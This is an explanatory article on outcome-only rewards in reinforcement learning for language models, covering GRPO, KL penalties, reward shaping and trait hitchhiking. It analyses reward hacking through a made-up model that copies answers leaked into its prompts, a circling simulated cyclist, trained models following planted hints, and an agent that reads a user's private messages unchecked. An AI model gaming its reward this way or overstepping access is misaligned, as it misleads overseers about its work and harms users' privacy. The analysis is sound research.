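# Outcome-only rewards: what they leave open about how an output is produced, and how this relates to Goodhart's law

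## Background: rewards that see only the final output

An outcome-only reward is a score for training an AI system that depends only on the task and the system's final output. A model that works out the right answer to a sum earns the same score as one that guesses it. Developers use these rewards to teach language models mathematics and programming, and increasingly to teach them to carry out long tasks with software tools.

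Many procedures can produce the same answer, so a score based only on the answer leaves open which procedure the system will learn. Sometimes that hardly matters, but when the designers also care about the procedure, the score is only a proxy for what they want. This relates to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it.

### From a task to a reward

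A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. It first learns to predict a very large body of writing. The training that follows is called post-training, which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three methods: fine-tuning on example responses, training on human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Outcome-only rewards are used mainly in RLVR, the newest of the three.

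In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This can work without showing the model a correct solution. The model being trained is called the policy. For each task, it defines a probability distribution over everything it might write or do.

Suppose a model is given an equation to solve. It writes out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, in which it may try an approach, drop it and try another, and then it gives an answer. The answer is the final output, and everything between receiving the task and giving the answer is the path.

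With an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, the path to the final output also includes actions. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy chooses an action, the environment carries it out and returns the result, and the policy chooses again, until it stops or runs out of budget. The paper mainly uses AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in digital applications, where an agent writes and runs code for dozens of turns. Hidden tests check the resulting state only after the agent has finished, so the final output is that state rather than a sentence or a number.

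The policy receives a task *x*, generates a path *z* and produces a final output *y*. An outcome-only reward is a function *r*(*x*, *y*), while a process reward, which depends at least partly on the path, is a function *r*(*x*, *z*, *y*). Training adjusts the policy to raise the average of *r* over many tasks and attempts.

The literature often defines outcome rewards a little differently. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome-level reward by its timing. The reward is zero at every token except the last, where the complete response receives one score. If a judge read all of the reasoning and gave it a single grade at the end, that grade would satisfy the definition. It would not be outcome-only in the sense used here, because it would depend on *z*. The questions about unseen procedures arise from what the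 score depends on, regardless of when it is given.

### What does the scoring

A verifier is a program or model that marks a final output as correct or incorrect. In the simplest case, it compares the output with a known correct answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) defines the reward in RLVR this way.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of how a team at Amazon post-trained an openly available model, shows how simple such checks can be. In the reasoning stage, 83.5% of the problems required an answer in a marked box, which a program matched against a reference answer with a median length of five tokens. For logic puzzles, the team ran small checking programs on the model's output, and for science questions they used approximate text matching. In the programming stage, the scoring program took the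 last block of code in the response and ran it on up to 50 tests. The reward was 1 if the code passed all of them and 0 if it failed any, regardless of what the model had written before that block.

When outputs are hard to check mechanically, a second language model can grade them. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with an outcome-based reward from two such judges. A fast judge grades every attempt and passes the doubtful cases to a stronger one.

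An outcome-only reward doesn't strictly need a verifier at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a learned model that scored responses for helpfulness. DeepSeek had it look only at the final summary, so as to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning underneath. (A separate safety model read the whole response, reasoning included, and so supplied a process reward.)

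### What the algorithm does with the score

A reward of 1 or 0 has to become a change in the model. The usual way to do this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

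Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, the number DeepSeek used, and 4 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless detour on the way to a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

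If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward on that problem. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes before it can learn from an outcome-only reward. Pu and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both successes and failures as 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* is the size of the group. For a hard task with *p* = 0.05, this probability is only 34% for a group of 8 and about 81% for a group of 32.

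Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the formulation in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the number β sets the strength of the penalty.

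Training recipes differ considerably in how they penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Chang and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for the reasoning stage and for most of the programming stage. Pu and colleagues kept a light penalty and used the original model as the reference throughout. They argue that agents have to train repeatedly on a small pool of tasks, and that without the penalty the policy narrows until it stops exploring. They say recipes with plenty of fresh problems can benefit from dropping it.

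### Why developers use outcome-only rewards

Developers reward only the final output partly because there is often nothing else for the model to learn from. Answers to problems are much easier to find than the reasoning behind them. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) says reinforcement learning is the predominant approach because chains of thought are rare in raw training data. With reinforcement learning, developers let the model generate its own chains of thought and reward it based on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward requires a person or another model to judge the intermediate steps. Researchers have found substitutes that take less work than human step labels, but comparing a five-token answer with a reference answer takes even less.

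Reliability is at least as important a reason to use outcome rewards as cost. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to add step-level supervision, acknowledges that outcome rewards are dependable and hard to cheat as long as the verifier is trustworthy. Models that grade reasoning steps are learned, and they can be biased or badly calibrated. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, for either outcomes or steps, because it had observed that such models invite reward hacking in large training runs (the policy finds ways to raise the score that don't serve the score's purpose). Out of the same concern, the Amazon team put mathematics and programming first in training, because their rewards are the hardest to game, and put the stage that relied on a judge's preferences between open-ended responses last.

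Another reason DeepSeek rewarded outcomes was that its researchers suspected human patterns of reasoning might hold a model back, and that a model free to find its own might do better. They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained with reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model used tags to separate its reasoning from its answer. During training, its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began checking its own work and trying alternative approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. The result is strong evidence that rewarding answers is enough to produce a model that gets answers right, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning behind those answers is sound.

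By 2026 outcome-only rewards were standard, at least among developers who publish their methods. *ConsensusBench* (September 2026) calls outcome-based reinforcement learning the dominant paradigm for training language models to reason. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and agentic tasks with checkable solutions. Pu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 only when an attempt passed every test. That model topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. Much of this evidence comes from open models. Chang and colleagues complain that most developers report their post-training in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it.

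Purely outcome-only rewards are rarer than the label suggests, though. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes the usual reward for models that reason about sound recordings as a point for the right answer plus a smaller term for a valid format. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, so for its successor DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. Chang and colleagues penalized reasoning longer than the shortest correct attempt in the group. Strictly speaking, the language reward and the length penalty are process rewards, because they depend on the reasoning, but they measure only its language and length, so short reasoning entirely in English can score well on both even if it is a guess.

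In other systems, such as *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the outcome still decides whether an agent has solved its task, but a separate process weight decides whether a particular step in a successful attempt deserves credit. The motive for such additions is that, as *AudioRSI* observes, a plain outcome reward treats a lucky guess the same as a careful analysis and gives the model no hint about how to reason, so the model has to find out by trial and error.

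### A small example

A made-up case helps to pin the problem down. A model meets problems of one kind, say equations with a whole number as the solution, and by an oversight the answer has leaked into each prompt. The model has three procedures. It can derive the answer by algebra, it can guess numbers and check them, or it can copy the leaked answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the model behaves like this:

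| Procedure | Share of attempts | Right when used | Contribution to average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the answer | 60% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Guess and check | 30% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Copy the leaked answer | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| All attempts | 100% | 64% | 0.64 |

The average reward starts at 0.64, and training is meant to raise it. The people who wrote the problems presumably hoped for a model that does algebra, but their reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), has no term for whether the model does algebra, guesses or copies. This leaves open what determines the procedure the trained model will use.

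## Why different procedures earn the same reward

It helps to write out what training maximizes. For a task *x*, the policy gives every combination of a path *z* and an output *y* a probability, π(*z*, *y* | *x*). The expected reward is the reward of each combination weighted by its probability:

expected reward = Σ over *z* and *y* of π(*z*, *y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*)

With an outcome-only reward, *r*(*x*, *y*) has the same value for every path that ends in *y*. The probabilities of all those paths can therefore be added together first, which gives π(*y* | *x*), the total probability of the output:

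expected reward = Σ over *y* of π(*y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*)

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains models to reason from experts' answers, points out that π(*y* | *x*), the probability of output *y* given input *x*, is a sum over a combinatorially large and often effectively unbounded set of reasoning traces. The reward depends only on that sum, not on how the probability is divided among the traces.

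Basic probability splits the policy into two factors:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*y* | *x*) · π(*z* | *x*, *y*)

The factor π(*z* | *x*, *y*) is how often the model took path *z* when it gave the answer *y*. It doesn't appear in the expected reward, so it can change in any way without affecting that reward, as long as the frequency of each answer stays the same. This is also true when the reward is averaged over many tasks.

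In the example with the leaked answers, the starting model gets about 47% of its right answers from algebra, 37% from guessing and checking, and 16% from copying. A model that was also right 64% of the time but copied all its right answers would score the same.

The same fact limits what anyone can infer from a right answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which trains a model to judge reasoning steps, notes that a correct outcome is consistent both with reasoning that was valid throughout and with an error followed by a recovery. The outcome is evidence for one explanation over the other only if that explanation makes it more likely.

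In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about learning in models that reason before predicting the next word of a text. They split the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) into two terms. One term adjusts the answer the model gives after a piece of reasoning. The other adjusts the reasoning, weighting each piece by how well the answers that follow it score. If the model reaches a point where it would give the same answers whatever reasoning it had written, every piece of reasoning has the same weight and the second term averages out to zero. Training can then keep improving the answers while the reasoning becomes what they call "a decorative byproduct". They also prove that some policies with the highest possible reward produce reasoning that has no connection to the text, but the proof doesn't show how often training arrives at such a policy.

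### The flat optimum

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) treats everything the model generates as one sequence, which a verifier marks as valid or invalid. With this right-or-wrong reward, the highest possible expected reward is 1, and a policy reaches it exactly when it produces only valid sequences. If there are at least two valid sequences, infinitely many policies reach it, because a policy can divide its attempts between the two in any proportion. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set of policies, so maximizing the reward gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

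He illustrates this with five possible sequences, three of them valid, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. A policy that always produces the first valid sequence scores 1. So does a policy that spreads its attempts over all three. (A KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of policies close to the reference model.)

Dymetman also notes that the best policy is unique when a single sequence has the highest reward. An equation with one solution does not meet this condition. The verifier checks only the answer, so every text that ends with the right number is valid, and there are an enormous number of such texts.

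Suppose the model in the example gets so good at algebra that its derivations never fail. It then scores 1 whether it derives every answer, copies every answer, or derives some and copies the rest, even though the people who wrote the problems would care a great deal which of these it did.

Without a term that encourages variety, any distribution over correct paths achieves the same best value, as the appendix of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows. Yet the paper also states as a proposition that any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct path. The mistake comes from misreading a theorem about linear optimization, which guarantees that some optimum lies at a corner of the set of possible policies, meaning a policy with only one path, but not that every optimum does. Ma and colleagues did find that a model's average confidence rose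 during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But because a policy that uses many correct paths is just as optimal, the reward alone can't explain why a model narrows to fewer.

### When procedures don't tie

All of this depends on the procedures succeeding equally often. At the start of the example they don't. If *d*, *g* and *c* are the shares of attempts in which the model derives, guesses and copies, the expected reward is

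0.5*d* + 0.8*g* + 1.0*c*

Moving ten percentage points of attempts from algebra to copying raises the average reward by 0.05. Under an outcome-only reward, a procedure that gets more right answers therefore earns a higher average reward, and no other difference between procedures affects the average.

*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the incentive to call a tool for an agent that can use tools to examine images and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. At any point in the agent's reasoning, this incentive is the expected reward if it calls a tool minus the expected reward if it doesn't. The incentive is positive when a call makes a correct answer more likely. It is zero when the call doesn't affect the answer, so the agent can make a pointless call or skip it and expect the same reward.

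Unequal success rates are also the best argument for outcome-only rewards. If the leaked answers are removed and the solutions are seven-digit numbers, guessing almost never works. Algebra then succeeds far more often than the alternatives, even if it works only 50% of the time, so a reward based only on the final answer will still favor it. Whether an outcome-only reward favors the intended procedure depends on whether the tasks allow another procedure that works as well for the model, which can't be determined from the reward alone.

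### Late rewards and path-blind rewards

Researchers often attribute the weakness of outcome rewards to timing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, says the main problem is that one final reward supervises many tokens. It treats this as a case of delayed reward and credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choices deserve credit for a later result.

Credit assignment is difficult, but solving it wouldn't determine which procedure the model should use. A perfect method would give full credit to the tokens that made a right answer more likely. In the example, those would include the tokens with which the model looked up the leaked answer.

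A reward's timing and what it depends on can combine in four ways:

| | Total depends only on the output | Total depends on the path |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | Comparing the answer with a reference answer | One grade for the whole chain of thought |
| A score at every step | Step bonuses that cancel out by the end | A mark for the correctness of each line |

A reward given only at the end can still depend on the individual steps, and overlooking this leads to mistakes in reading the research. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. The paper defines outcome supervision as revealing the sum of the rewards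 for all the steps, so a poor step lowers the total even when the final answer is right. The theorem therefore doesn't show that checking only final answers is as good as checking steps, because a learner that sees only whether the answer matched doesn't receive that total.

An older experiment shows that the difference matters in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to score solutions to mathematics problems, using up to 200 sampled solutions per problem. They kept the solutions the same and varied only the labels. One set of reward models learned from a label on every step and another from one label per solution, with both kinds of label supplied by a larger model trained to judge steps. A third set also learned from one label per solution, but that label came from an automatic check of the final answer.

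Lightman and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of 500 solutions to each new problem. The models trained on step labels did best. Among those trained on a single label per solution, the ones whose labels came from the larger model did noticeably better than the ones whose labels came from checking answers. Both kinds of label were given once per solution, so the timing of feedback can't explain the gap. Lightman and colleagues attribute it to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the larger model could catch but the answer check could not. They consider the larger model's labels the more relevant version of outcome supervision, though they acknowledge that answer checking is more explicitly based on outcomes. They tested how well the reward models select solutions, and didn't go on to train the model that wrote the solutions.

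### Step rewards that cancel out

Adding rewards at every step can also leave the choice of procedure just as open as rewarding only the outcome. Research on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal, proves this.

Shaping can lead an agent to collect the added rewards without reaching the goal. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip by going back and forth forever. Klassen also quotes a 1998 report of this problem occurring in practice. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles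 around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state. For a language model, a state is the task plus everything written so far. The bonus for moving from state *s* to the next state *s*′ is

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

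where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, meaning no discounting, the bonus is just the change in potential. Moving toward the goal earns 3 points, moving away loses 3, and riding in circles earns nothing extra.

Adding up the bonuses along a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ gives

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*ₜ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀)

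Each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The starting state is the task itself, so this amount doesn't depend on what the model writes. The bonuses therefore shift every policy's expected reward by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays the same, including which ones are optimal.

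The bonuses cancel even if the potential measures exactly what the designers care about. Suppose a judge in the equation example scores how much sound algebra the model has written so far. A blank page scores 0, the first good line raises the score to 0.4, the second raises it to 0.7, and the final state scores 0 by definition. The derivation earns bonuses of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7, which sum to 0. Copying the leaked answer earns a bonus of 0 at every step. Both attempts end with a total reward of 1, so copying is still optimal even though the judge scored every line.

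The potential must be zero at the final state. Otherwise Φ(*s*ₜ), the judge's verdict on the complete path, stays in the total, and the step bonuses amount to a single grade for the procedure, given at the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a potential learned from data is not guaranteed to be zero at the end, so designers have to impose this condition.

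The cancellation fails easily, as it does for the tool-use bonus in *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The model answers a question about an image just before it uses a tool and again afterwards, and each answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The bonus is the later score minus the earlier one. Feng and colleagues justify it as a form of potential-based shaping, but nothing subtracts the later score when the attempt ends. If the tool turns a wrong answer into a right one, the bonus is 2, while an attempt that was right all along gets 0, though both end with the same right answer. The bonus therefore favors some paths over others. Feng and colleagues say that their training only approximates the theory, and they don't claim that it guarantees an unchanged optimum.

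*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for the quality of a model's thinking as the potential, and presents a theorem that the optimal policy doesn't change. If that guarantee holds, bad thinking that always gets the right answer remains optimal. Shaping can still affect how fast a model learns and what it learns on the way. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. In plain GRPO, shaping has no effect, because the group's average shifts by the same constant as every attempt's total. It matters only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

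Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which policies are optimal, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives two examples. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which paths a learner prefers, and a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer paths or delay finishing. So a designer who wants step rewards to change the final procedure has to give up the guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

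Many step rewards in use don't measure whether a step is sound. A common way to get them without human labels is to let the model continue from a partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This estimates future success, which Pan and colleagues report evidence can be unrelated to whether the steps so far are correct. A model that has just found the leaked answer would get an excellent estimate. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding each step's advantage, the change in expected success it brings about, leaves the best policy the same as under the original reward. If the original reward checked only answers, these step rewards give the model no more reason to prefer one procedure over another. They also construct a task where rewarding the level of expected success instead of the change produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third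 of the maximum reward.

### Proofs, costs and actions

A machine-checked proof is a partial exception, because the output contains the argument. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, checks that every step of a proof follows from what came before. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a reward given only at the end of such a proof. This reward is still a function *r*(*x*, *y*), but *y* is the whole proof, so an unsound argument fails.

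Rewarding a valid proof leaves open how the model found it. The model earns the same reward whether it understood the problem, tried hundreds of tactics at random or remembered the proof from its training data. Different valid proofs of the same theorem also earn the same reward. In the equation example, requiring a derivation in Lean would mean that copying the bare number no longer works, but a model could still read the leaked solution and then write a valid proof that it satisfies the equation. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the designers wanted a correct argument or a model that can find one unaided.

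Penalties for length or time are another kind of exception, since they make the reward depend on one feature of the path. Suppose every procedure in the example always succeeds, and the designers subtract 0.001 for each token. A derivation of 300 tokens scores 0.7 and a copied answer of 10 tokens scores 0.99, so the penalty favors copying. Guessing and checking for 300 tokens still earns the same reward as 300 tokens of algebra. Discounting has a similar effect, since a right answer is worth less the longer it takes. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of research on agents, lists rewards based on length among the common additions to outcome rewards, used to limit redundant reasoning or to trade accuracy against computation.

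Even length can be included in the reward in a way that cancels out over the full response. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model's length prediction as a potential, so that steps that appear to bring the response closer to its end earn a bonus, without directly rewarding short responses. Under the usual assumptions, this doesn't change the task's objective, but that guarantee no longer directly applies if the potential changes while the policy is learning.

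A language model can in principle write any reasoning and follow it with any answer. Agents that act on the world have less freedom to vary their procedure without changing the outcome, because their actions help determine it. Only some sequences of actions lead to a given end state. For example, an agent can't leave a message in someone's inbox without sending it.

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday, and a program then checks the calendar to set the reward. If the agent deletes another appointment to make room, a check of the whole calendar will catch the deletion, but a check of that one meeting won't. A wider check treats more of the effects of the agent's actions as part of the output. But the agent might also have read the user's private messages to find out when everyone was free. Reading them doesn't change the calendar, so no check of the calendar could give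 this agent a different reward from one that made the same calendar changes without reading them.

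## What decides between procedures: the starting model, success rates and chance

An outcome-only reward doesn't distinguish between procedures that succeed equally often, yet a trained model uses some of them more than others. One reason is that the model already favored some of them before reinforcement learning began. If training includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model (usually the starting model), the optimal policy uses equally successful procedures in the same proportions as the reference model.

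### The reference model's proportions

Let *w* stand for a complete attempt, meaning a path together with its final output. The reference model generates it with probability *a*(*w*) and the policy with probability *q*(*w*). With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

average of *r* under *q* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *a*)

where KL(*q* ‖ *a*) is the average under *q* of log[*q*(*w*)/*a*(*w*)]. To find the best policy, define a new distribution *p* by multiplying each attempt's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

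*p*(*w*) = *a*(*w*) · exp(*r*(*w*)/β) ÷ *Z*

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives *r*(*w*) = β[log *p*(*w*) − log *a*(*w*) + log *Z*]. Putting that into the objective makes the terms with *a* cancel, which leaves

β log *Z* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* and *p* are the same, so the best policy is *p*.

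If two attempts earn the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays what it was in the reference model. If one successful attempt was three times as likely as another before training, it is still three times as likely at the optimum. Among attempts with equal reward, the penalty therefore favors those the model was already more likely to produce.

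In the example with the leaked answers, the reference model succeeds in 64% of its attempts. The optimal policy succeeds in about 83% of its attempts at β = 1, 93% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.2. Algebra, guessing and copying keep the same shares of the successes at all three settings.

As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy's failure rate also falls toward zero, and the policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to its successful attempts, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Dymetman proves that the filtered model is the closest to the reference model of all policies that always succeed. At β = 0 exactly, these policies again all score equally, but any positive β, however small, favors the filtered model among them.

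β is hard to interpret without knowing how good the starting model was. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate takes a β of about 0.23 if the starting model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. This makes the coefficients that different teams publish hard to compare.

Replacing the reference model every 400 steps, as DeepSeek does, wouldn't change the proportions at the optimum, since equally rewarded attempts would still get equal factors each time. But if the proportions have shifted for some other reason before a replacement, the penalty then keeps the model close to the shifted proportions.

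### Policies that can't keep the proportions

The rule assumes that the policy can take any form, which a neural network with a fixed design can't. To match the filtered model, the network has to adjust its probabilities at every point where the text could branch, so that it produces all the successful texts in the right proportions. Producing the same successful text every time is much easier, because the network only has to learn one likely next token at each position.

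Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then pushes training toward a few correct outputs. The difference between two policies' scores on the penalized objective is

difference in success rate − β · (difference in divergence from the reference model)

When β is small, the second term has little effect, so a slightly more successful policy scores higher even if it has drifted much further from the reference model. He compares two policies in his example with five possible sequences. The first succeeds 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions. The second succeeds 98% of the time but produces a single sequence in 88% of its attempts. With his numbers, the second scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but training can't produce it if the network can't represent it.

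He also ran a small experiment in which this happens. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can reliably match the first token only when the middle token determines what the first one was. Repeating the same token throughout is one way to do this. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, whereas the filtered model puts about 49% on the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on a single sequence.

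Dymetman points out that the same kind of policy can stay much closer to the filtered model if it is trained on a different measure of distance. But in this toy example, the closest policy by one such measure produces valid sequences only about 39% of the time, against 35% for the starting model, so keeping the variety means giving up most of the improvement.

Collapse can also happen when the policy can represent the filtered model. In a version of the experiment where the last token could depend on both earlier ones, training with a weak penalty still narrowed the policy to very few sequences, because the early push toward validity concentrated it on them first. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty made the collapse much milder. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies a related effect under the name "rich-get-richer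 dynamics". Dymetman presents his account as a qualitative prediction about language models and doesn't claim to prove that they must collapse.

### Procedures that succeed more often

In the running example, the filtered model uses the procedures in the same proportions as the starting model's right answers did: 46.9% algebra, 37.5% guessing and 15.6% copying. All its attempts succeed, so filtering again would change nothing.

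These shares apply when each procedure succeeds equally often on every problem. The optimum applies to each task separately, so the shares also depend on which problems each procedure fails on. If algebra always worked on half of the problems and never on the other half, its overall success rate would still be 50%, but filtering would leave about 32% of answers derived, 48% guessed and 20% copied. On the problems that algebra can't solve, all the remaining answers would be guessed or copied.

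Filtering also assumes that the policy can learn to produce the derivations that work without the ones that fail, for instance by no longer dropping minus signs. Suppose it can't, and the only thing training can change is how often the model picks each procedure. If each round of training reinforces the successful attempts in proportion to how often they occur, then

new share = old share × success rate ÷ average success rate

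The first round gives the same shares as filtering. This time, though, half of the derivations still fail and a fifth of the guesses do, so the shares keep moving:

| Rounds | Derive | Guess and check | Copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 64% |
| 1 | 46.9% | 37.5% | 15.6% | 69% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 47.2% | 38.4% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 24.3% | 75.3% | 95% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 99% |

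A procedure becomes more common as long as its success rate is above the current average. Guessing grows for four rounds and then declines, because by then the average has passed guessing's success rate of 80%. Someone who stopped training at round 4 would conclude that the reward favors guessing.

A KL penalty limits these shifts but doesn't preserve the original proportions here, because the procedures no longer receive equal rewards. Each procedure's optimal share is proportional to its starting share times exp(success rate/β). At β = 0.1, the optimal shares are about 3% algebra, 28% guessing and 69% copying. With the same penalty and starting point, a policy that could learn individual successful paths would still derive 47% of its answers by algebra.

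Real models presumably fall between these extremes, since they get better at a procedure while also changing how often they use it. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of training, suggests that some motivations may become dominant because their reward can increase faster than that of others, a property the commenter calls "learnability".

Suppose that in the example, algebra's failure rate halves after every round, starting from 50%, while guessing still succeeds 80% of the time. After ten rounds, the model derives about 57% of its answers, guesses 11% and copies 33%. Algebra loses share at first, but its success rate nearly matches copying's before copying can take over. Actual training takes many small, noisy steps instead of clean rounds, and the loss formula adds its own biases.

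### Traits that accompany success

Reinforcing a successful attempt reinforces everything in it, including features that had nothing to do with the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

Let *s*(*w*) measure how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let *T* be its average over the policy's attempts. Let ω(*w*) be the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities also have to add up to 1. If a step changes the score of the same attempt by Δ*s*, the new average of the trait is the old policy's average of ω · (*s* + Δ*s*), so

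Δ*T* = average(ω*s*) − average(*s*) + average(ωΔ*s*)

Since ω averages 1, the first two terms together are the covariance of ω and *s*:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + average(ωΔ*s*)

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when attempts that show more of the trait become more likely. The last term, called transmission, measures changes in the trait within the same attempt. It is zero for a trait that can be read from the text alone, because the text is the same whichever version of the model produced it.

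In the first round of the example, every copied answer becomes 1/0.64 = 1.5625 times as likely. The selection term for copying is 0.1 × 1.5625 − 0.1 = 0.056, so copying rises from 10% to 15.6%. Suppose that copied answers, and no others, happen to begin with the word "Sure". The covariance is the same, so "Sure" also rises to 15.6%, although it never helped the model get an answer right.

Soubki and colleagues checked the principle in a simulation with 512 tasks and 16 possible responses to each. Each response had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned the reward, and the trait itself did not affect the reward. The trait spread during training when it was more common among high-quality responses and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones.

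They then tried it on a language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, such as a statement that another person had suggested option D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. They ran training three times for each condition, with different random seeds. Each run had 100 updates on 1,600 questions in total, with eight responses per question and no KL penalty.

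To measure the influence of hints, they gave each trained model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint named another wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1. The results were:

| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
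|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

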